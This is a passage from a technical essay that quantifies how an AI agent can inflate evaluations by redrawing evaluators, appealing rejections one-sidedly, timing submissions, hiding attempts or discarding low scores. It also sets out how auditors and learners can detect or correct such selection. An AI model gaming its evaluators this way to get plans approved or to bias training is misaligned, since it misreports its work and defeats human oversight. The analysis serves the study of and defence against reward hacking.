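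2. The chance that at least one of n draws lands in A is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is nq. This holds even if the draws are not independent.
3. The reported outcome is therefore in A with probability at most nq, whatever method the agent uses to choose it.

This still holds if the agent stops early, because the skipped draws could only have added to the chance in step 2. The same argument covers average harm. If every outcome has a loss of zero or more, the loss from the reported answer can't exceed the combined losses of all n answers, so the expected loss is at most n times that of a single draw.

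Suppose that one evaluator in a thousand would approve a dangerous plan. With ten draws, the agent gets approval at most 1% of the time. For work that 30% of evaluators would approve, the same calculation gives a limit of 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound protects against rare outcomes much better than against common ones. It also applies to each question separately, so an agent that submits 10,000 dangerous plans with ten draws each may still get about 100 of them approved.

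The count must include every draw the agent can get by any route. An agent that may ask three evaluators a day for ten days has thirty draws, and could expect its highest score to be 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The bound also assumes that q stays the same, so it fails if the agent can persuade evaluators between draws.

### How different the selected answers are

The factor n limits the largest change in any probability, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the average change. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the outcomes that selection produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

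For the best of n draws, the calculation is short if ties are impossible. Replace each score by its rank u, the share of single draws that would score lower. For one draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), because the chance that all n ranks are below u is u^n. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), which equals log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. Under the new density that average is −1/n, so

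divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 nats for two draws, 1.40 for ten and 3.62 for a hundred. The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter, since the calculation uses only ranks.

The number can be used to estimate how quickly an auditor could detect selection. Suppose the auditor knows the distribution of single draws and wants to determine whether an agent is reporting those or the best of ten. If the agent is selecting, each reported score adds 1.40 nats of evidence on average, which multiplies the odds of selection by about four. Three or four scores would typically move the auditor from even odds to 100 to 1. If the agent keeps the better of two draws, the auditor needs about 24 scores. Detection is harder in practice because high scores may also come from good work.

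Keeping the best of ten draws is also an efficient way to raise the mean score. Any method that changes a normal distribution of scores by a divergence of at most D nats can raise its mean by at most √(2D) standard deviations. Keeping the best of ten produces a divergence of 1.40 nats, so the limit is 1.67 standard deviations, and the actual rise is 1.54. An agent that can only recognise the highest number therefore gets over 90% of the largest increase possible for that divergence.

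Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound, although researchers who train language models by sampling several responses and keeping the best have often treated it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. However many draws the agent takes, it can at most make the better outcome certain, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For approvals with p = 0.3, the ceiling is log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats.

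*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) connects the average change with the largest by bounding the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give more weight to large changes as their order rises. For the best of n, the bound approaches log n as the order grows, which corresponds to the factor n.

### Retries with new and repeated evaluators

When a retry goes to a fresh random evaluator, both leniency and occasion noise vary between draws. If leniency has variance V and noise has variance W, the score has a standard deviation of √(V + W), and the expected gain is m_n × √(V + W). Under the same-evaluator rule, a repeated question goes back to whoever answered it first, so only the noise varies and the expected gain is m_n × √W.

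| Retry rule | Expected gain | Gain if V = W = 1 and n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh evaluator each time | m_n × √(V + W) | 2.18 |
| Same evaluator each time | m_n × √W | 1.54 |
| Same evaluator, who never varies | 0 | 0 |

The same-evaluator rule removes less than a third of the gain in this example. It works better when evaluators differ a lot from each other but each is consistent. In Sunkavalli's data on AI judges, a judge's own inconsistency made up only about a fifth of the variance that an agent could exploit by retrying with fresh judges. If the scores were normally distributed, the gain would be proportional to the square root of the variance, so the rule would leave an agent about 45% of its gain from retries.

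In the pool of Ada, Ben and Carla, ten tries with a newly drawn evaluator each time raise the average score from 70 to 79. Ten tries with the first evaluator drawn raise it to about 74, because each evaluator almost certainly has at least one good day in ten. Work assigned to Ada then scores 80 and work assigned to Carla scores 68. Much of the unfairness between agents therefore remains, but no agent can do anything about it.

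If an agent may reword its question, it can still gain from repeated draws when the AI judge runs without randomness. Such a judge gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so repeating the same question doesn't help, but each new wording can act as a new draw.

### What the evaluators have in common

The same-evaluator rule reduces the gain because two scores from one person tend to be wrong in the same direction. The correlation ρ between two scores measures this tendency. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Two evaluators' errors can also be correlated if the evaluators had the same training or misread the same kind of work.

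Hiltunen and Rho (2026), in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*, write equally correlated normal scores in a form that makes the effect easy to see. Each standardised score is

X_i = √ρ × Z_0 + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i

where Z_0 is common to all the scores, Z_i belongs to score i alone, and all the Z's are independent standard normal variables. The common part is the same for every draw, so it can't affect which draw is highest, and it averages zero. Only the second part contributes to the gain:

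expected highest score = √(1 − ρ) × m_n

Owen and Steck (1962) had already shown, in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, how to calculate such averages for correlated scores from the averages for independent ones.

| Correlation | Gain from ten draws, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 |
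| 1 | 0 |

Because of the square root, a correlation of 0.5 removes only 29% of the gain, and an agent could recover that by taking a little over 40 draws instead of ten. The same-evaluator rule is a special case in which the two scores come from one person and have a correlation of V/(V + W). When the variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5 and the gain falls from 2.18 to 2.18 × √0.5, or 1.54.

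The result doesn't depend entirely on normality. For equally correlated scores of any distribution, the general bound that Viakhirev and colleagues prove becomes (n − 1)/√n × √(1 − ρ), which contains the same √(1 − ρ) factor. But zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. For ten uncorrelated scores, the worst possible gain is 2.85 standard deviations, compared with 2.12 for independent scores with the same total variance. An operator who has only checked that correlations are zero can't assume the 2.12 limit.

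They tested eight configurations of one language model on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how far the best reported score exceeded the best true accuracy. The excess was 3.1 percentage points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points when each answered a different set of eight. Part of the difference comes from using fewer questions, which makes each score about 2.8 times as noisy. But using the same questions also reduces the excess, because the configurations then share good and bad luck, which doesn't affect which one ranks first.

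Correlations between AI judges are often substantial. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured averages of 0.49 to 0.71 on three datasets. At those correlations, by the formula above, an agent would gain 54% to 71% as much as it could from uncorrelated judges with the same overall spread of scores.

This creates a dilemma for the operator, because diversity among evaluators helps when all their answers count. Arbuzov gives the variance of an average of k scores with equal pairwise correlation ρ as ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times the variance of one score. The average of ten uncorrelated scores therefore has an error of 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.74 when the correlation is 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise finds that lower correlation reduces the error an agent can exploit by searching for work that a whole panel overrates. But if the agent can choose among the ten evaluators'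 individual answers, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0 increases its gain from 1.09 to 1.54 standard deviations. Replacing a varied pool with a uniform one is a poor solution, because the shared error then affects every answer.

### Appeals by one side or both

Suppose each randomly drawn evaluator approves with probability 0.3, and the agent may appeal a rejection to a second evaluator. The agent wins immediately 30% of the time. It appeals in the other 70% of cases and wins 30% of those, which adds 21 percentage points. Its overall chance is 51%, the same as the chance of at least one approval in two independent draws.

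If someone else can also appeal approvals, and each side appeals whenever it loses, every case goes to a second evaluator. If the second ruling is final, the first has no influence on the outcome, and the chance of approval is 30% again.

Real parties do not appeal every time. Let a be the share of rejections that the agent appeals and b the share of approvals that the other side appeals. Adding up the cases gives

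P(approval) = p + (a − b) × p × (1 − p)

The bias depends on the difference between the two appeal rates. If the agent appeals every rejection and the other side appeals half the approvals, the chance of approval is 40.5%. If both appeal a tenth of their losses, it is exactly 30%. Giving both sides a right of appeal therefore provides no protection if only one of them uses it. When the question is what people want, there may be no opposing side to contest an approval.

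The order of appeals also matters. If both sides may appeal the first ruling but only the agent may appeal the second, the agent's chance returns to 51%, because the second ruling replaces the first.

One-sided appeals are still useful when evaluators make mistakes. Arbuzov relates such arrangements to work by the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, who compared organisations where one approval is enough with those where every reviewer must approve. Suppose an evaluator approves good work 80% of the time and bad work 30% of the time.

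| Rule | Good work approved | Bad work approved |
|---|---|---|
| One ruling | 80% | 30% |
| Only the agent appeals | 96% | 51% |
| Only the other side appeals | 64% | 9% |
| Both always appeal, second ruling final | 80% | 30% |

Letting only the agent appeal reduces wrongful rejections from 20% to 4% but makes wrongful approvals much more common. That may be a good tradeoff when the request is harmless, but it is a very bad one when the request is dangerous. Letting both sides appeal avoids the bias, but in this model it doesn't improve accuracy, because the second evaluator is no better than the first. It would do so only if appeals went to someone more careful or better informed.

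### Choosing when to ask

An agent can also get the effect of several draws while asking only once. Suppose a chance device assigns one evaluator to each shift and the operator publishes the rota. The agent reads it, waits for Ada and expects 76 instead of 70. If it can also recognise Ada's good days, it gets 80. Each assignment was random, but the agent saw the result before submitting its question. This makes the process riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, as it is for the child who knows what each parent will say.

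The gain depends on how well the agent can predict its score. Suppose it chooses among n shifts using a forecast whose correlation with the score is r. For normal scores, a forecast one standard deviation above average means an expected score r standard deviations above average, so choosing the shift with the best forecast gains r × m_n standard deviations. With ten shifts and a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.77 standard deviations. An agent that can't predict its score gains nothing by choosing its shift, so the rota's visibility matters more than the number of shifts.

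Sometimes the agent must accept or reject each shift before seeing the next. If it can see exactly how generous the current shift is, the best rule can be found by working backwards. The agent must accept the last shift, which is worth 0 on average. With two shifts left, it should therefore accept anything above 0, which makes that position worth 0.40. With three left, it should accept anything above 0.40, which makes that position worth 0.63. With ten left, the position is worth 1.28, compared with 1.54 if the agent could go back to the best shift. The same figures apply to retries when only the latest answer counts.

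Waiting and asking again usually cost something. Let c be the cost of each draw, in the same units as the score, and suppose the agent may continue for as long as it likes. It should stop at the first score above some threshold t. At exactly t, one more draw must be worth no more and no less than its cost. A new score X improves on t only if it is higher, and then by X − t, so the threshold satisfies

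average of max(X − t, 0) = c

For standard normal scores, the left side equals φ(t) − t × (1 − Φ(t)). If c is 0.1, the solution is about 0.90. A single draw exceeds this threshold 18% of the time, so the agent takes about 5.4 draws on average.

| Cost per draw | Threshold | Average number of draws | Average score accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.94 | 38 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 1.45 |
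| 0.4 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.90 | 1.2 | 0.33 |

A penalty for each draw reduces redraws but doesn't eliminate them. Even when the penalty is a full standard deviation, an agent that has to submit something will try again after a very low score, and its accepted scores are still 0.33 standard deviations too high on average. Stopping at a threshold also produces higher scores than keeping the best of a similar number of draws fixed in advance. With a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations, the agent's accepted scores average 1.45 standard deviations above the mean after about 5.4 draws. The best of five draws averages 1.16, because some of the five are taken after the agent already has a high score.

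A bound similar to the factor-n bound applies here. If w is the chance that one draw meets the threshold, the agent's accepted score has the same distribution as a single draw restricted to those that meet it. No outcome can become more than 1/w times as likely as in a single draw, and Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is log(1/w). With w at 18%, the largest factor is about 5.4, even though the agent occasionally needs many more draws than that.

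When several agents compete, they may redraw even if they gain nothing from it on average. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses a contest in which each player pays for draws until accepting one, and the highest accepted value wins a prize. In the symmetric equilibrium, the probability that a player accepts a given draw equals the number of players times the cost of a draw, divided by the prize. If two agents compete and a draw costs 1% of the prize, each waits for a score in the top 2%, which takes 50 draws on average. Their combined costs then equal the prize on average, so neither can expect a profit. If scores are normally distributed, the scores they submit are still about 2.4 standard deviations too high on average.

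In this model, agents are less selective when they have more competitors, because each has a smaller chance of winning. With ten agents and the same costs, each redraws until it gets a score in the top 10%, which takes ten draws on average. The submitted scores are still 1.75 standard deviations too high on average, and the winning score is even higher.

### Discarding unwelcome answers

An agent can also collect answers honestly and then leave some out. If the scores are normally distributed, removing every score below the mean raises the average by 0.80 standard deviations, and removing only the lowest tenth raises it by 0.20. In general, removing every score below a cutoff t standard deviations above the mean raises the average by φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)) standard deviations, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions and t is negative for a cutoff below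 the mean.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the formula to systems that modify themselves and keep changes that seem to help. Suppose a change makes a system worse by one standard deviation of measurement noise. Measurements of its effect are right on average, but the system accepts the change only if the measurement shows an improvement, which requires noise above one standard deviation. When the system accepts such a change, the measurement overstates the effect by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

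Discarding covers the whole range between an honest average and keeping only the best answer. The University of Washington table gives the expected value of each rank in a sample, from which one can work out the average of the highest few out of ten:

| Answers passed on, out of ten | Average, in standard deviations above the true mean |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0 |
| Highest nine | 0.17 |
| Highest five | 0.74 |
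| Highest three | 1.07 |
| Highest one | 1.54 |

An agent that leaves out one answer for every question raises all its averages by 0.17, though each omission may look like ordinary data cleaning. Asking more questions doesn't reduce this error. An average of 100 independent scores normally has a standard deviation of 0.1, so with 100 or more answers the shift is larger than the random variation.

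When evaluators answer yes or no, an agent can select even more crudely by passing on only the approvals and presenting its work as having unanimous support. If ten evaluators each approve independently with probability 0.3, three will approve on average, and the agent will have at least one approval 97% of the time.

Filtered answers also agree more closely than the full set. After the agent removes every score below the mean, the rest have 0.60 times the original standard deviation, so a learner that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will rely on them more.

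## Why selected answers mislead, and when a learner can correct for them

An agent that keeps the best of ten scores reports a number that is too high on average. Inflation is the expected amount by which a selected score exceeds the true value. How much a learner should subtract depends on what changed from one score to the next. If the agent submitted new work each time, the highest score probably went to better work than usual. If it sent the same work to ten evaluators, the work did not improve and the whole gain is inflation.

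### The optimizer's curse

Selection produces this bias even when every score is unbiased on its own. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. On average, the recommended option is worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value was overestimated.

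*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, in which the chosen option is the one with the highest estimate and the best option is the one with the highest true value.

1. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. Its estimate therefore exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best option's true value.
2. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. It therefore exceeds the best option's true value by at least as much as the best option's own estimate does.
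3. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero. The chosen option's error therefore averages zero or more.

Step 3 works because the errors have no influence on which option is truly best, though they do influence which one the analyst chooses.

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ clearly in value. With three equally good options, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates' error. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler reported that it is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. A faulty simulation had originally given 0.22 and 0.05, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than they first thought. Equal options are the worst case. An agent that sends one piece of work to several evaluators and chooses among their scores faces this case, because every score estimates the same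 true value.

### Correcting for the curse by shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst already knew. Suppose the true values of an agent's work follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and the error in a score is normal with variance e². By Bayes' rule, the expected true value of work that received a given score is

m + λ × (score − m), where λ = s² / (s² + e²)

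The factor λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in the work. Because it is less than 1, the formula pulls every score towards the mean, an effect called shrinkage. If the work averages 70 and both standard deviations are 6 points, λ is one half, and a score of 83 becomes an estimate of 76.5.

Shrinkage removes the curse because the shrunken estimate is the average true value of all work that would receive that score. A learner that sees ten scores for ten pieces of work and picks the highest has used only information that the estimates take into account, so its estimate for the chosen piece is right on average.

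The correction depends on the prior, the distribution of true values that the learner assumes beforehand. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) simulated 100,000 quantities, measured each with noise, and selected the 932 with the most striking measurements. With the correct prior, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so for 95.3% of the selected quantities. With a prior that treated all values as equally plausible, and so applied no shrinkage, the figure was 65.4%. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst should get the right distributions. This is harder if the learner is part of the agent, because the agent could then gain by assuming its own work is usually excellent.

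### New work or only a new evaluator

A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* separates real gains from inflation. The paper derives it for self-modifying systems, but it applies equally to an agent choosing among pieces of work. If the errors are independent, and m_n is again the expected highest of n standard normal draws, then on average

- the highest score exceeds the mean by m_n × √(s² + e²),
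- the true value of the chosen work exceeds the mean by λ times that amount,
- the remaining share, 1 − λ, is inflation.

| Standard deviation of true values (errors have 1) | Gain in score from the best of ten | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same work, new evaluators) | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 0.69 |

If report quality and evaluator error each have a standard deviation of 6 points, an agent that writes ten reports and submits the highest-scoring one can expect a score of about 83 and a true value of 76.5. Choosing among its own reports has improved its output. An agent that sends one average report to ten evaluators can expect a top score of 79, but the report is still worth 70.

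A learner that can't tell these two agents apart will apply the wrong correction to one of them. Ordinary shrinkage turns the second agent's 79 into 74.6, still well above 70. The learner's prior describes how much reports vary, but here the report did not vary between draws.

Yekutieli shows how large the difference can be. Suppose students' abilities follow a standard normal distribution, an exam adds a standard normal error, and any score above zero passes. One student has passed with a score of 1. If every student sits the exam once, this student's expected ability is 0.5. If students who fail resit until they pass, it is only about 0.1. Passing on a single attempt is evidence of ability, but with unlimited resits everyone eventually passes, so the pass alone is not. To correct for resits, the learner divides the usual probability of each level of ability by the chance that a student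 at that level would pass on one attempt, which gives more weight to lower levels of ability.

Some Bayesian statisticians see no need to adjust for selection. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, quote Philip Dawid's argument that a Bayesian has already taken all the data into account, so the reason a quantity attracted attention doesn't matter. This is correct if each selected score comes with newly drawn work, or if the learner sees all the scores. It is wrong when a learner sees only the best of ten scores for the same work and treats it as a single draw, which misdescribes the data. Rasines and Young recommend adjusting whenever it is unclear how the selection worked.

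### Selecting for noise

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classes this kind of error as a Goodhart effect, in which the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used in its place collapses once someone optimises the measure. Two of the paper's four variants arise from selection alone.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. The optimizer's curse is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because shrinkage corrects the estimate but cannot raise the quality of the selected work to match its score.

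The damage can accumulate when a system repeatedly keeps whatever scores well. If every change makes a self-modifying system worse by one standard deviation of measurement noise, as in the earlier example, each change still has a 16% chance of appearing to be an improvement. If the system tries ten such changes in each round and considers only the one that scores best, it accepts a harmful change in 82% of rounds. As *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* points out, performance then falls steadily while every accepted change appears to be an improvement.

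A stricter threshold helps only if some changes really are better than others. If the true effects of changes have a negative mean μ and standard deviation s, and measurement error has variance e², the best rule for a single decision is to accept a change only when its measured effect exceeds −μ × e²/s². With μ = −1 and e² = 1, the threshold is 1 if s = 1 and 4 if s = 0.5. As the true effects become more alike, the threshold rises without limit, because a high measurement is then almost certainly luck. Scores from redrawn evaluators are at that limit because all the draws concern the same work, so no threshold on the best score can make redrawing a way to find better work.

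### Selecting into extremes

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes, and selecting on the measure favors extreme cases. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. A simplified model may fit ordinary cases well and fail elsewhere, or the underlying relationship may change past some point. Their example of the second cause is an instrument that measures wind speed accurately up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it.

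Evaluators have limits of this kind too. An evaluator's scores may track quality closely among ordinary reports, but if an agent asks hundreds of evaluators about the same mediocre report, the highest score may come from someone who misread the question or confused two reports. Shrinkage based on ordinary scores does not account for such mistakes. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

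How bad the extremes are depends on how often evaluators make very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

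Suppose the true values of reports follow a standard normal distribution, as do the errors of 99% of the evaluators in a pool. The other 1% are erratic, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10.

| Score | Expected true value if no evaluator is erratic | Expected true value if one in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

When all the errors are normal, a higher score always means better work on average. An exceptional score requires either exceptional work or an exceptional error, both are rare, and the likeliest explanation is some of each. With an erratic evaluator in the pool, a score of 6 almost certainly came from that person, and it says little about the work. A report that scored 4 is then a much better choice than one that scored 8. (Strictly speaking this pool's errors are not heavy-tailed, but they behave in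 the same way over this range.)

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) extends the point to RLHF, which penalises a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the model can get an arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty while its true usefulness hardly changes. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². A model that gives answers with errors above 10,000 in 1% of cases raises its average reward by at least 100, with a divergence of only 0.13 nats. If errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 100 would require a divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

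The same paper proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, optimisation under the penalty does produce real improvement. It reaches similar conclusions for selection that keeps only high-reward answers. These results assume that the agent can vary its work. If only the evaluator changes, the work does not improve, whatever the error distribution, but heavy tails make the inflation larger and let it keep growing with more draws.

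### How inflated answers steer later behaviour

A selected answer does more damage when a learner uses it to work out what people want. Suppose annotators compare two responses, A and B, and the agent gains if A wins. Whenever an annotator prefers B, the agent asks another annotator, up to some limit, and passes only the final verdict to the learner. The learner fits the usual RLHF formula as if each verdict were the only one anyone gave.

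| Annotators the agent may ask | Recorded wins for A if the answers are equally good | Fitted reward of A minus B | Recorded wins for A if its true reward is 1 lower | Fitted reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 27% | −1 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.10 | 47% | −0.14 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1.95 | 61% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 6.93 | 96% | 3.09 |

With three tries, the learner concludes that the worse answer is better. More data makes it more confident in this conclusion, because the recorded frequencies settle at the inflated values.

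Training then amplifies the error. Under the usual divergence penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies its earlier odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the fitted difference in reward. If β is 1, the two answers are equally good, and the model previously gave them equally often, three tries are enough to make it seven times as likely to give A as B. It will keep favouring A even in conversations where it doesn't ask an evaluator.

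Inflation is proportional to how much evaluators disagree, so it can change a learner's rankings. It would do less harm if it raised every score by the same amount, because rankings depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose one kind of report is worth 70 and evaluators' scores for it have a standard deviation of 3, while another kind is worth 65 and its scores have a standard deviation of 10. If the agent keeps the best of ten scores for each report, the kept scores average about 75 and 80. The learner will prefer the worse kind because evaluators disagree more about it, and the agent will produce more of it.

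Inflated scores can also distort later comparisons. When a system compares each new candidate with its current version on the same test, any luck that helped the current version win counts against the candidate. A lucky version may then survive against better candidates that don't share its luck, an effect that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calls lock-in.

### When selection makes evidence better

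A selected observation can be more informative than a random one if the learner knows how it was selected. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compare a decision maker who sees one random observation with one who sees the highest of several and knows how many there were. If the errors are normally distributed, the one who sees the highest makes better decisions, because the highest observation is too high by a predictable amount and varies less than a random one.

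The highest of ten standard normal errors averages 1.54, with a standard deviation of 0.59. A learner that knows there were ten draws can subtract 1.54 and will typically be off by 0.59, compared with 1 for a single unselected draw. The following table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for each way of using the draws.

| Draws | Highest score, after subtracting its expected excess | Average of all scores |
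|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

The same correction works in the pool of Ada, Ben and Carla, where no score can be more than 10 points too high. The highest of ten random draws is 9 points too high on average. After subtracting 9, the learner is typically off by 2.3 points, compared with 6.3 for one draw and 2.0 for the average of all ten.

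This is a strong objection to treating every redraw as a loss. A learner that knows the number of draws and the distribution of errors can do better with a selected score than with an unselected one. But the agent already has the other nine scores, and the learner would do even better if it saw them too. Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that seeing only the best observation may be worthwhile when examining each extra one takes a lot of work, as in an exam where candidates pick the questions they answer.

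The benefit also depends on the shape of the errors. Selection helps with normal errors because very large ones are so rare that the highest scores bunch together. It makes decisions worse with exponential errors, which have a thicker upper tail, because the highest of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a single error. With Gumbel errors, which lie between these two cases, selection raises the scores without changing their spread. In the pool with one erratic evaluator in a hundred, ten draws include that person about 10% of the time, and subtracting 1.54 can then leave an error of 10 or more.

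Retrying until a score passes is worse than keeping the best of a fixed number of attempts. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a decision maker who sees only observations above a threshold is worse off than one who sees random observations, even when errors are normally distributed. If the threshold is high, passing scores cluster just above it for both good and bad work.

With yes-or-no answers, the value of a selected approval depends on how strict the evaluators are. Suppose they approve good work 80% of the time and bad work 30% of the time. A single approval multiplies the odds that the work is good by 2.7. If the learner knows only that at least one of ten evaluators approved, the factor is 1.03, because nearly all work passes. But if evaluators approve good work 20% of the time and bad work 1% of the time, at least one approval in ten still multiplies the odds by 9. Ten draws also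 yield at least one approval for 89% of good work, compared with 20% for a single draw. A learner with very strict evaluators may therefore gain from allowing a known number of retries.

### When the number of attempts is unknown

All these corrections require the learner to know how many draws the agent took. If the learner assumes ten and the agent took a hundred, subtracting 1.54 standard deviations leaves the score almost one standard deviation too high. If an honest agent took only one draw, the same subtraction makes its work look 1.54 standard deviations worse than it is.

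Uncertainty about which agents select their answers can cancel the whole advantage. Suppose half of all agents report a single draw, the other half report the best of ten, and the learner can't tell them apart. Without other information, the learner can at most subtract the average excess, 0.77. Its typical error is then 1.12, larger than the error of 1 it would have if everyone reported a single draw. It also underrates agents who report a single draw by 0.77 on average and overrates the others by the same amount.

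This gives honest agents a reason to start retrying. In a version of Di Tillio and colleagues' model where the sender of the evidence privately chooses how many draws to take, the sender takes extra draws because each one makes the evidence look better. The decision maker expects this and discounts the evidence. With Gumbel errors, the extra draws then change nothing, and the resources spent on them are wasted. With normal errors, the decision maker can still benefit if each draw uses few enough resources, because the extra draws make the highest score more precise.

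That model assumes that the sender doesn't know the truth when deciding how many draws to take. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, also consider a sender that does know. It may draw more often when the truth is unfavourable, which can make the best result less informative. An agent that recognises its own poor work could do the same. If good work is one standard deviation better than bad work, and the agent submits the good work once but takes five draws for the bad, the bad work scores higher on average, by 0.16 standard deviations.

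### Hidden experiments and persuasion

Two recent papers examine hidden attempts in models of persuasion, where a sender gathers evidence and a receiver acts on it. Both compare the sender's payoff with its commitment payoff, the most it could expect by committing to run one experiment of its choice and publish the result.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the sender runs a public experiment, can then run more in private, and chooses which of the private results to disclose. If the receiver knows the maximum number of private experiments, the sender still gets its commitment payoff, because it can run that many uninformative experiments and disclose them all to prove that it has hidden nothing.

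The sender gets less than its commitment payoff in every equilibrium if the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about how many experiments were possible and the sender would be tempted to look further after its ideal experiment. In one of the paper's examples, a receiver chooses action 0 if the probability of a good state is below 1/3, action 3 if it is above 2/3, and action 2 in between. The sender wants the highest action. If its public experiment leaves the probability at 1/2, it can privately find out the truth and disclose it only if the state is good. A trusting receiver would then choose 3 in the good state and still choose 2 in the bad one. But a receiver who suspects such a search will take silence as bad news, which undermines the original evidence.

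The receiver's uncertainty about whether the sender had one private attempt or none is sometimes enough to keep the sender from getting its full commitment payoff, but the general proof relies on many possible numbers of attempts. A sender with one more attempt than another can copy the other's strategy and use the extra attempt to search for favourable evidence. If each extra attempt always raised the payoff by at least some fixed amount, enough attempts would push it past its upper bound. The sender therefore can't get its full commitment payoff once enough different numbers are plausible. When the receiver is almost certain of one number, there is an equilibrium that gives the sender nearly its full commitment payoff. But if there is no upper limit on the number of attempts the receiver considers possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender gets only what it would get by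 revealing the whole truth.

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a more favourable result without a public experiment. The receiver knows only the probability of each possible number of attempts. If the sender can always run at least one experiment, and the receiver has a response that suitably punishes unexpected disclosures, the sender gets its commitment payoff in some equilibrium.

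In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it only if the probability that it is good is at least 75%. If the seller has one attempt, its ideal test passes every good product and a third of bad ones, so a product that passes has exactly a 75% chance of being good. If the seller instead has one attempt with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on, it averages two attempts. It can then use a stricter test that still passes every good product but passes bad ones only 20% of the time. A bad product now has a one-in-three chance of passing at least once, so a disclosed pass again implies a 75% chance that the product is good, because the stronger evidence from each attempt compensates for the hidden retries.

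The two papers are compatible. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the receiver may hold any belief after an unexpected disclosure, even a belief that contradicts conclusive proof, while Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept such proof. When Arieli and Stewart also impose that requirement, they need an extra condition. For senders whose preferences do not depend on the truth, this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' condition that the sender is not tempted to look further. In the product example, the favourable result also fails if there is any chance that the seller could run no test.

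The most useful of these results for a learner is the proof that no draws are hidden. If an operator fixes the number of draws and the agent must account for every one, the learner can use all the answers or correct for the selection. Arieli and Stewart's example suggests that a learner can sometimes do without the exact number of draws if it knows the probabilities and requires stronger evidence from each draw.

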